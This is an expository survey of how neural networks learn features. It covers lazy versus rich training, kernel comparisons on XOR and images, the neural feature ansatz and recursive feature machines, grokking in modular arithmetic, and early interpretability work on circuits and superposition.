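Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training lazy when a model follows its linearisation throughout. They showed that this depends less on width than on the scale of the model's output. For example, the one-parameter model h(w) = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 with an output of 0 and has to reach an output of 1. If α is 1, w has to grow to 1.414, which increases the slope of h with respect to w by 41%. If α is 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the slope changes by 0.5%. Both models fit the target perfectly, but only the one with α = 100 behaves like its tangent line.

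For squared loss, their general criterion is the quantity

κ = (distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²,

with everything measured at the start. If κ is far below 1, training is lazy. In the example κ equals 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for the small multiplier and 0.005 for the large one. In a ReLU network without biases, large initial weights do the same job as a large multiplier. Tripling every weight in a two-layer network multiplies its output by nine, so training becomes lazier, provided the starting output stays near zero. Training in which the representations change substantially is called rich.

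Chizat and colleagues tested how this difference affects generalisation by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU units. With two-dimensional inputs, 15 training examples and 20 student units, the problem was small enough to plot the path of every unit. The student's units rotated to point in the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. Training loss was near zero in both cases, so both students interpolated the same data, but only the one that started with small weights came to resemble the teacher.

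In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 student units, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also recorded the best test loss at any point in training, which showed that the lazy students generalised poorly even with early stopping. Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment with 200 units, changing only a multiplier on the output. The units clustered around the teacher's directions when the multiplier was 0.1 but stayed almost where they started when it was 30.

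Whether a very wide network learns features or stays lazy depends on how its output scales with width. With a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the width, each activation has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Their maximal update parameterisation scales each layer so that it changes as much as possible while the activations stay bounded as width grows. They also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network either learns features or trains with a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling gives a fixed kernel only in the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width that use it do learn features. Yang and Hu computed both limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from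 text. The feature-learning limit separated American cities from states, while the kernel limit placed them essentially at random.

### Two relevant coordinates among a thousand

The advantage of learned features is easiest to calculate when the label depends on a small part of the input. Suppose an input has d = 1,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and its label is −x₁x₂. The label is the XOR of the first two coordinates, and the other 998 are irrelevant.

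The tangent kernel of a fully connected network compares two such inputs only by their dot product. The two relevant coordinates add +2 or −2 to the dot product if the inputs have the same label, and 0 if the labels differ. The irrelevant coordinates add random noise of about ±32. On average, the square of the dot product is 1,002 for inputs with the same label and 998 for inputs with different labels, and the kernel can separate the labels only by this small difference.

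A simple kernel predictor takes a weighted sum of the training labels. Each label's weight is the squared dot product of its input with the new input, minus 1,000. Each example contributes 2 on average in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 1,411, so n examples give a signal of 2n and noise of about 1,411√n. With 1,000 examples, the signal is 2,000 and the noise is about 45,000, which is too much for useful prediction. The signal equals the noise only at about 498,000 examples, or roughly d²/2.

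Choosing better weights does not change this rate. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the same task with the two relevant axes rotated by 45 degrees. They proved that with up to d² examples, no weighted sum of tangent-kernel similarities can bring the error below a constant that does not depend on d. A network can solve the task with four hidden units. If training on n examples finds the best network under a small penalty on the weights, the error is at most of order √(d/n), so the number of examples needed grows like d. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that a kernel built from so many random features cannot concentrate on the few informative ones.

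That proof assumes that training finds the best network. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both layers at once learns XOR from about d examples times a power of log d. When d is 1,000, the two relevant coordinates typically make up about 4% of the length of a unit's weight vector at the start. The network's output is tiny at this stage, so the units evolve almost independently, and in many of them the relevant part grows exponentially. As it grows, so does the unit's weight in the second layer, which speeds up the growth. A small fraction of the units can therefore dominate the output, so it does not matter much if the others have not learned the relevant coordinates.

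These theorems describe how the number of examples required grows with d, and they don't give a practical estimate of that number. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves a similar result for batches of at least d(log d)¹⁴ examples. For d = 1,000, the logarithmic factor alone is over 500 billion, so the guarantee requires far more examples than the kernel's d². The paper's experiments are more encouraging, with a network of only 20 units learning XOR in high dimensions.

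Even with feature learning, some such targets still take many examples to learn. If the label is the product of k of the d coordinates, kernels need on the order of dᵏ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a network trained on the signs of its gradients can learn this target from about dᵏ⁻¹. For three coordinates among 1,000, that is a million examples instead of a billion, ignoring logarithms and constants.

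How easily a network learns a target depends largely on whether it can do so in steps. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can learn x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and then find x₃. Glasgow describes a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that how hard a target is for gradient descent depends on the largest number of new coordinates the network has to find at once, which is one for this sum and three for the product x₁x₂x₃ alone. Abbe and colleagues have proved that a network trained one layer at a time can learn targets for which this number is one from about d examples, whereas a kernel needs about d³ examples for the sum above. If the label instead depended on all 499,500 products of two coordinates, with unrelated coefficients, a network would have nothing to single out, and there would be no reason to expect it to beat the kernel's rate.

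### Strong components before weak ones

Rich training also changes the order in which a network learns. The clearest case is a network without nonlinearities, y = W₂W₁x, where the extra layer changes how training proceeds but adds nothing to what the network can express. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case exactly for inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

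They split the relation between inputs and outputs into components, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output and has a strength s. (Mathematically, this is the singular value decomposition of the input–output correlation matrix.) For a given component, let a be its weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second. The network has learned the component once ab equals s. If the components start out separate from one another, gradient descent in small steps gives da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), in suitable units of time. By the product rule,

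d(ab)/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab).

The factor s − ab is the remaining error, and a² + b² is the tangent kernel for this component. A single-layer model has a constant 1 in place of a² + b², so it learns the same fraction of every component in the same time, strong or weak. In the two-layer network with small, equal starting weights, a² + b² is 2ab, which is close to zero at first. Learning is slow until the component has grown a little, and then it speeds up. Writing u for ab and u₀ for its starting value, the solution is

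u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

With u₀ = 0.001, three components of different strengths develop as follows.

| Strength of component | Time until half learned | Learned at t = 2 | Learned at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 1% | 5% |

The same equation also describes lazy training. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, with s = 1, b only has to reach about 0.1. The kernel, a² + b², then rises from 100 to 100.02, so it is nearly constant. If a and b both start at 0.03 instead, the kernel grows about a thousandfold.

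Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated by a branching tree, so items on nearby branches had similar properties. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, although their components did not start out separate. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this may not be true on other tasks.

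This order of learning could help with generalisation because chance correlations in a training set tend to be weak, though Simon and colleagues report this as a hypothesis. If the component of strength 0.25 in the table were noise, a network stopped at t = 5 would have learned nearly all of the signal of strength 1 but only a twentieth of the noise. A network that trains for long enough learns the weak components too, so the order alone cannot explain why interpolating solutions generalise. A narrow hidden layer excludes weak components permanently, since a linear network with r hidden units learns only the r strongest. A component's strength depends only on the training data, so a network will also learn a correlation early if it is strong there but absent elsewhere.

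### Kernels and networks on images

Chizat and colleagues directly compared feature learning with fitting fixed features on CIFAR-10, using wide versions of two standard image networks. They in effect linearised each network by multiplying its output by ten million, and checked that its units were active for the same inputs before and after training. The table also includes two published methods with fixed features.

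| Model | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | learned | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, standard | learned | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | fixed | – | 84.2% |
| Scattering features, designed by hand | fixed | – | 82.3% |
| VGG-11, linearised | fixed | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | fixed | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 points between the standard and linearised networks overstates the value of learning features, because the linearised networks did not even fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, in which some directions in the linearised problem train far more slowly than others. This optimisation failure means the result doesn't show how well the kernel could have done with the data. They also cite a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid the problem, that reached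 77.4% without the altered copies of images that practitioners commonly add to training sets. The best fixed-feature method in the table comes within seven points of the better network. These results suggest that learned features are worth several points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that the lazy regime doesn't describe the networks people use in practice.

The gap can disappear on easier images. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) compared two-layer networks with kernels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten categories. The trained network, its kernel and even a second-degree polynomial had similar accuracy. As the researchers added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, all the methods became less accurate, but those with fixed features got worse much faster, leaving the trained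 network much more accurate than the rest.

Their explanation is based on whether the informative directions in the data are also the ones that vary most. Suppose the label depends on d₀ of the d input dimensions, and inputs vary r times as much along those as along the others. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the amount of data a kernel method needs depends on an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². Take d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10. If all directions vary equally, the effective dimension is 1,000, and learning a quadratic target takes on the order of a million examples. If the relevant directions vary ten times as much as the others, the effective dimension falls to 10, and about a hundred examples may be enough, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

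In ordinary photographs, most of the variation is in coarse patterns of light and dark, which are also the most informative about what the picture shows. A fixed similarity measure therefore compares images by roughly the right properties without any training. The added noise removed that advantage. Feature learning matters most when the informative directions don't stand out in the inputs and can be found only by using the labels. Simon and colleagues make a related point, that linearised models often predict that networks need much more data than they actually do.

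### Changed representations and useful ones

Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that it requires at least that training change the hidden activations for a given input. This condition is enough to distinguish rich training from lazy training, but it doesn't imply generalisation, because a network could change its activations a great deal while memorising random labels. In a stronger sense, feature learning means that the representation comes to match the structure of the task, as when a student's units line up with the teacher's, or when units in the XOR network come to depend mainly on the two coordinates that matter. Only feature learning in this stronger sense could explain success on new data, and testing that explanation requires knowing which structure is relevant.

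In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Hardik Rajpal and Dan Goodman set up an experiment in which that structure is known. They used six systems, five of them chaotic, that each trace a path through three-dimensional space. A random rotation turned each point on a path into ten numbers, with some noise added, and the model had to predict the next step. The model had a "reservoir" of 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, followed by a trained layer called the bottleneck and a linear readout. They trained it on three of the systems, under many rotations.

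Without the bottleneck, the model fitted the training data but failed on new rotations of the same systems and on the three systems that were not in its training data. With the bottleneck, it did about equally well on both. The trained layer also recovered the underlying three-dimensional paths, so the model learned features in the strong sense.

The best bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input, although the hidden paths have only three dimensions. Narrower layers did worse and wider ones only slightly worse, so the experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that squeezing the data through a narrow layer forces a model to generalise. A ten-unit layer also doesn't rule out any prediction that a direct readout could make, because the bottleneck and the readout are both linear and the model predicts ten numbers. As in Saxe's networks, the extra linear layer seems to have changed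 which solution training selects. The comparison doesn't show exactly why, because the bottleneck was trained by gradient descent and the readout by a different method, so adding the layer also changed the training. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a model could generalise in this way without such a compact representation.

Learned features can also do harm, because a network that adapts to one task may discard information that another task needs. Rajpal and Goodman cite work in which too much compression late in training made categories easier to tell apart but made the representation less useful for other tasks. Fixed features don't have this problem because they don't depend on the labels.

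Lazy training can work very well if the kernel's fixed features suit the task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of text is trained further for a particular purpose, is nearly linear. The linearisation is around the trained model's parameters, so the kernel is built from features that the model learned in its earlier training. The kernels in the XOR example are so wasteful because they come from a random starting point. Some researchers describe grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, as a shift from lazy to rich training within a single run.

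## A proposed law for which features are learned

Rich training changes a network's representations, but this does not explain which features the network will learn. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed a formula for these features, which they called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). Under this proposal, each layer amplifies the directions in its input that most affect the network's output. They published a later version of the paper in *Science* in 2024.

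### Measuring which directions matter

For a function f with one output, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters instead.) Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, the outer product, whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the gradient's jth and kth entries. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the mean of these matrices over the n training examples:

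G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², which ignores its second input, and the four data points (1, 5), (−1, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, 7). The gradient is (2x₁, 0), so at these points it equals (2, 0), (−2, 0), (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Each outer product has (2x₁)² in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The four corner entries are 4, 4, 16 and 16, with a mean of 10, so

G = [[10, 0], [0, 0]],

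where each inner bracket is a row. The second input has no effect on the output, and its row and column are zero. The plain average of the gradients would be (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that neither input matters.

The off-diagonal entries of G show which combinations of inputs matter. For f = (x₁ + x₂)², the two entries of the gradient are always equal, so G is a multiple of [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 1), because raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. For the XOR target −x₁x₂ with 1,000 coordinates, G has 1s in the first two diagonal entries and zeros for the 998 irrelevant coordinates.

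The ansatz applies this measure to every layer of a trained network:

WₖᵀWₖ ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇fₖ(hₖ₋₁(xᵢ)) ∇fₖ(hₖ₋₁(xᵢ))ᵀ.

Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k, hₖ₋₁(xᵢ) is the input that reaches the layer for example xᵢ, and fₖ is the network from that layer on, as a function of the layer's input. ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The left side describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction v, since vᵀWₖᵀWₖv is the squared length of Wₖv. If a network had learned x₁² and obeyed the law, its first layer would have zero weight on x₂.

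### How well the law fits trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the law by correlating the entries of the two matrices. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) extended the law to image networks by taking gradients with respect to the small patches of the image that each filter processes one at a time.

| Trained networks | Correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP |
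|---|---|
| Five hidden layers, 121 classification tasks on tabular data | median above 0.85 |
| Face photographs, first layer, four tasks | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| Face photographs, layers 2 to 5 of one network | above 0.78 |
| AlexNet and VGG13, trained on ImageNet | above 0.9 in every layer |

The abstract of the *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, adds recurrent networks and transformer-based language models to the architectures covered.

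Part of this match follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, so the AGOP equals WᵀAW, where A is the average outer product of the gradients of g. Both sides of the law therefore contain W. The law adds the claim that A behaves roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that later layers do not systematically ignore directions that the first layer amplifies. In the convolutional networks, the correlations were lower before training than after, so training produces at least some of the agreement. For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights, which removes randomness that would otherwise have lowered the correlations.

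The matrices often highlight something recognisable. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one of them with its first layer frozen. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network had much lower test error, and the diagonal of its W₁ᵀW₁ formed a picture of glasses. For several face tasks, they then trained new networks on only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries (553 out of 27,648). Accuracy went up in many cases, which is good evidence that the largest entries corresponded to the useful part of the image.

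### Spurious cues

Under the law, whether a feature is learned does not depend on whether it makes sense to people. If a cue predicts the labels well and the network uses it, changing the cue changes the output, so the cue appears in the AGOP and, by the ansatz, in the weights.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of trucks and planes. They added a small star, coloured according to the category, to one corner of each photograph, and the trained network relied only on the star. When they joined CIFAR-10 photographs to handwritten digits, the network relied mainly on the digits.

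In the third example, the cue was already in the data rather than planted. A network trained to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces reached 90.8% test accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points. The network presumably relied on eye make-up or something else that tends to go with lipstick.

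Another experiment with the star used only 553 images for training and validation, 500 of planes and 53 of trucks. The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images and about 80% on the test images. Much later, test accuracy rose to 99.4% as the first layer came to detect the star. This is grokking by the usual definition, but the network was also learning a shortcut, which generalised because the test images had stars too.

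### Feature learning without a network

Even if the AGOP correlates with the weights, it could be a by-product of feature learning rather than its cause. To test this, researchers can add an AGOP step to a method that cannot learn features, then check whether it learns the same features as neural networks. Kernel methods are suitable because their measure of similarity is normally fixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues called the resulting algorithm a recursive feature machine (RFM), which works as follows.

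1. Set a matrix M to the identity, so that all directions in the input count equally.
2. Fit a kernel predictor f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) to the training data by solving a system of linear equations for the numbers αᵢ. One choice of kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))), where γ is a constant. Similarity then falls with distance, and M determines how much each direction adds to the distance.
3. Compute the AGOP of f on the training data and make it, or its square root, the new M.
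4. Return to step 2 and repeat for a few rounds.

The matrix [[10, 0], [0, 0]] from the example above reduces the distance between the points (1, 5) and (1, −3) from 8 to 0. The predictor then gives both points the same output, so a single example with x₁ = 1 is informative about every other input with x₁ = 1.

The first AGOP comes from a predictor that has not yet learned any features, so the procedure could fail at the start. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that it can still work for targets that depend on only a few directions. Under its assumptions, the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but its AGOP already identifies all the relevant directions, and the next round amplifies them. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), however, describes a setting in which the share of the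 AGOP that lies along the relevant directions shrinks to zero, even with unlimited data for computing the average.

On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of the first layer of a trained network. On a benchmark of 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a random forest, the best of 179 earlier methods, and 79.4% for neural networks. The RFMs took 40 minutes and the networks five hours. The same kernel without the AGOP step averaged 83.8%, so feature learning added only 1.6 points, and most of the lead over neural networks came from the kernel.

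Beaglehole and colleagues built two convolutional versions. One learns a single matrix for image patches, and the other, a deep version, repeats the process layer by layer. They compared both with a fixed convolutional kernel and a three-layer convolutional network.

| Test accuracy (%) | Fixed kernel | With AGOP, one layer | With AGOP, deep | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
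| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 29.8 |

The matrices learned from house numbers act as edge detectors, even on ImageNet photographs. Many trained image networks have similar detectors in their first layer, so neither gradient descent nor a layered network is needed to produce them. The AGOP step helped most on SVHN and on artificial tasks with noisy backgrounds, where fixed kernels do badly. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. Since a standard ResNet-18 exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10, this version of the mechanism does not reproduce whatever makes the best image networks so much better than kernels. A better test is difficult partly because computing a strong convolutional kernel for CIFAR-10 can take 300 to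 500 GPU hours.

### Grokking in a kernel method

A stricter test is a task where smoothness doesn't help. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on addition modulo 61, where numbers wrap around as on a 61-hour clock. The input has 61 places for each of the two numbers, 122 in total, and marks each number with a 1 in one of its places. The model trains on some of the 3,721 possible pairs and has to predict the sums of the rest.

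The kernel fitted the training data exactly in every round, so the training loss was always zero. For the first eight rounds or so, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved. Then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. The rise could not be predicted from either loss, but the matrix M had been changing steadily from the start. In the block of M that links the first number to the second, each row came to repeat the row above, shifted by one place. An entry in such a block depends only on the difference between the two numbers (or, in some cases, on their sum), so the pattern extends to pairs outside the training data.

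To check that this pattern was responsible, Mallinar and colleagues generated random matrices with the same shifted-row structure and used them to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel method then learned the task without any feature learning and did better than the RFM. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the transformed data, but failed to do so in 3,000 passes through the original data.

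Networks trained normally on half of the pairs developed the same pattern, and their first-layer matrices correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the AGOP. Penalising the size of the AGOP made networks grok in cases where they otherwise would not, as penalising large weights does. Mallinar and colleagues also proved a link between shifted-row matrices and the trigonometric algorithm that earlier work had found in networks trained on this task. The proof uses all the pairs and a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't quite cover the RFM.

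These results rule out several accounts of grokking as general explanations. An RFM has no layers of weights to shrink and does not use gradient descent. It also does not go through a lazy phase followed by a rich one, since its features improve from the first round. Networks might still grok for reasons that do not apply to kernels. Four directions in the input are enough to solve the task, but both RFMs and networks spread their features over many more.

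RFMs do not always behave like neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified RFM to close a gap between the two on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Derivations, exceptions and a rival law

The ansatz can be proved exact in some simple cases. Suppose the first layer starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Every unit's weights are then a multiple of the same vector, Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the output can depend on the input only along that vector. Both sides of the ansatz are therefore multiples of that vector's outer product with itself.

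*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the law holds throughout training for linear networks that start with balanced layers. With two layers, balance means W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, and gradient descent in very small steps preserves this equality. Since f(x) = W₂W₁x, the AGOP is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

In this case the weights match the square root of the AGOP, not the AGOP itself. Mallinar and colleagues also use the square root for nonlinear networks, following the main results of the *Science* paper. Taking the square root changes the relative strengths of the directions but not the directions themselves. If one direction has an AGOP eigenvalue of 16 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, their ratio in the weights is 16 to 1 under the original formula and 4 to 1 under the revised one.

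The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved a version of the law for deep ReLU networks whose later layers are random and infinitely wide. However, the proof holds for any first-layer weights, so it shows that the AGOP reflects the weights but not why training produces them. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) comes closer to an explanation. It studies how gradient descent aligns the two sides of the law early in training, and gives proofs for particular high-dimensional settings. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* also gives two counterexamples for nonlinear networks. The law fails in one, and the other shows that the law cannot fully account for generalisation.

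Simon and colleagues call the law heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate about the top eigenvectors. They cite work by Ziyin and colleagues (2024) and Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, as partial explanations. Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a replacement, which they derive from the fact that the gradient is zero once training has converged. If training includes a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, setting the gradient for one layer to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

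WᵀW = −(1/λn) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. Their law agrees with trained networks more closely than the ansatz does, and it also reproduces grokking in modular arithmetic. Because it follows from convergence, it is on firmer ground than a formula that researchers found by observation, but it does not apply in the middle of training.

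None of these derivations requires the labels to be meaningful. A network that has memorised random labels and converged under a weight penalty satisfies the formula of Boix-Adsera and colleagues just as well as one that generalises. The law therefore cannot explain generalisation on its own, by the standard set by the random-label experiment. It describes how a network comes to concentrate on the directions that affect its output. This helps on new data only if those directions also matter there, as the star and the lipstick examples show.

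### Directions without names

Researchers have since used RFMs on large language models. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among their applications, citing 2026 work by Beaglehole and others. Researchers can train an RFM to predict a label, such as whether a text is honest or deceptive, from a language model's activations. The top eigenvectors of the AGOP are then the directions that most affect the prediction. Researchers can monitor the model by measuring its activations along such a direction, or try to steer it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs.

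In that use, the ansatz supplies only a matrix, and people supply the meaning through the labels. Glasses and edges are easy to recognise because the first layer's inputs are pixels, which can be displayed as a picture, but a direction in the middle of a language model can't be displayed this way. Even in small models the meaning can be hard to find. When Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs on multiplication modulo 61, the matrix had no visible pattern within its blocks. The shifted rows appeared only after they reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2, a step that depends on a theorem from group theory.

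The matrix also omits much of what interpretability researchers want to know. Its eigenvectors are always at right angles, but meaningful features need not be. Swapping the units or mixing them by a rotation leaves WᵀW unchanged, so it cannot show which unit does what or how later layers combine the results. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers behind the ansatz, claimed only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively.

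## Features and circuits found inside trained networks

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits in trained networks. They examine each network piece by piece to learn what the directions in its activations mean and how later layers combine them.

Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in a layer's activations. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction for "wheel", then v·h should be large when the input contains a wheel and small when it doesn't. In the simplest case the feature corresponds to a single neuron, so v has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

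Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out this programme in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on reverse-engineering an image classifier. They claimed that features are the basic units of a network, that the weights join them into circuits a person can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

They mainly studied InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image, and each neuron's weights cover a small patch of the layer below.

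The first layer detects edges at various angles. The next few layers join edges into lines, lines into curves, and curves into circles. By the middle of the network, neurons detect wheels, car windows and car bodies. A neuron in the next layer detects cars. Its weights from the window neuron are positive in the upper part of the patch and negative in the lower part, and its weights from the wheel neuron are the other way round. It therefore responds to windows above wheels.

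A simplified version of the car neuron shows why the positions of the parts matter. Each part adds 1 to the neuron's total if it is in the correct half of the patch and subtracts 1 if it is in the wrong half, and the neuron fires when the total exceeds 1.5. An upright car scores 2, a wheel alone in the correct half scores 1, and an upside-down car scores −2, so only the upright car makes the neuron fire.

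Olah and colleagues had two kinds of evidence for the car detector circuit. They generated a synthetic image for each neuron by adjusting the pixels until the neuron responded strongly, a technique known as feature visualisation, and they read the weights between the neurons. The weights were what one would expect if the neurons' labels were right. The researchers tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly. They looked at photographs that activated those neurons strongly or weakly, drew artificial curves, rotated the inputs, and finally set the weights of a curve detector by hand. The handmade version behaved much like the original, which is strong evidence for their account of the circuit because a wrong account would probably have produced something that didn't work. They did not test the car detector in this way.

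### Why shared parts could help on new data

Circuits that detect objects from their parts give a network a plausible way to generalise. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images in each category. If wheels appear in 20 of the categories, the network can learn a wheel detector from about 25,000 images, far more than any single kind of vehicle provides. A car in an unfamiliar colour, seen from an unfamiliar angle, still has wheels and windows, which appeared in many of the training images.

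This argument meets the standard set by the random-label experiment, because reusing a feature helps only when the labels depend on parts that recur across images. Random labels do not depend on wheels or anything else in the image, so a wheel detector that helps with one example does not help with the next.

The size of this benefit is hard to calculate for photographs, but Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues calculated it for artificial data in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024). In their random hierarchy model, each category can be written as any of m groups of s high-level symbols. Each of those symbols can be written as any of m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different symbols. The network receives only the bottom level, a string of d = sᴸ symbols, and has to predict the category.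 Groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the category.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs about

P* ≈ n_c mᴸ

training examples, where n_c is the number of categories. Take eight categories, pairs of symbols (s = 2) and four synonyms for each symbol (m = 4).

| Levels | Length of input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
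|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 | about 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.6 billion | about 2,048 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 8,192 |

Each extra level roughly squares the number of possible inputs but only quadruples the number of examples needed. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer needed far more examples, a roughly constant share of all possible inputs.

The formula comes from correlations between the categories and pairs of symbols at the bottom of the hierarchy. A particular pair is slightly more common in some categories than in others, and its synonyms follow exactly the same pattern. With enough examples, a network can distinguish these correlations from chance and use them to treat the synonyms alike, which leaves an easier problem with one level fewer. Every level adds more alternatives to average over, which weakens the correlation between the bottom pairs and the category,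 so the number of examples needed to detect it grows by a factor of m. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the networks' hidden representations stopped distinguishing synonyms at about the same number of examples as the test error fell.

The result depends on those correlations as well as on the data being made of parts. One can compute the product of 32 numbers, each +1 or −1, by multiplying pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This task is as hierarchical as anything in the table, but no pair of inputs alone gives any information about the final product, so a network has no such correlations to start learning from. In photographs, a wheel alone is good evidence for a vehicle. The random hierarchy model also fixes the position of every part, unlike real scenes, so the numbers in the table are only a guide to the growth rate.

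### Superposition

The car detector was unusually easy to interpret. Many neurons in InceptionV1, especially in the later layers, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, neuron 55 in layer 4e, responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If neurons are generally like this, it isn't clear what researchers could learn from the weights between them.

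*Zoom In* suggested that some neurons respond to unrelated features because sharing neurons saves space. In the layer after the car detector, the car signal appeared to spread over a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so one set of neurons could represent both, and a later layer could distinguish them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and the name now covers the general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping representations.

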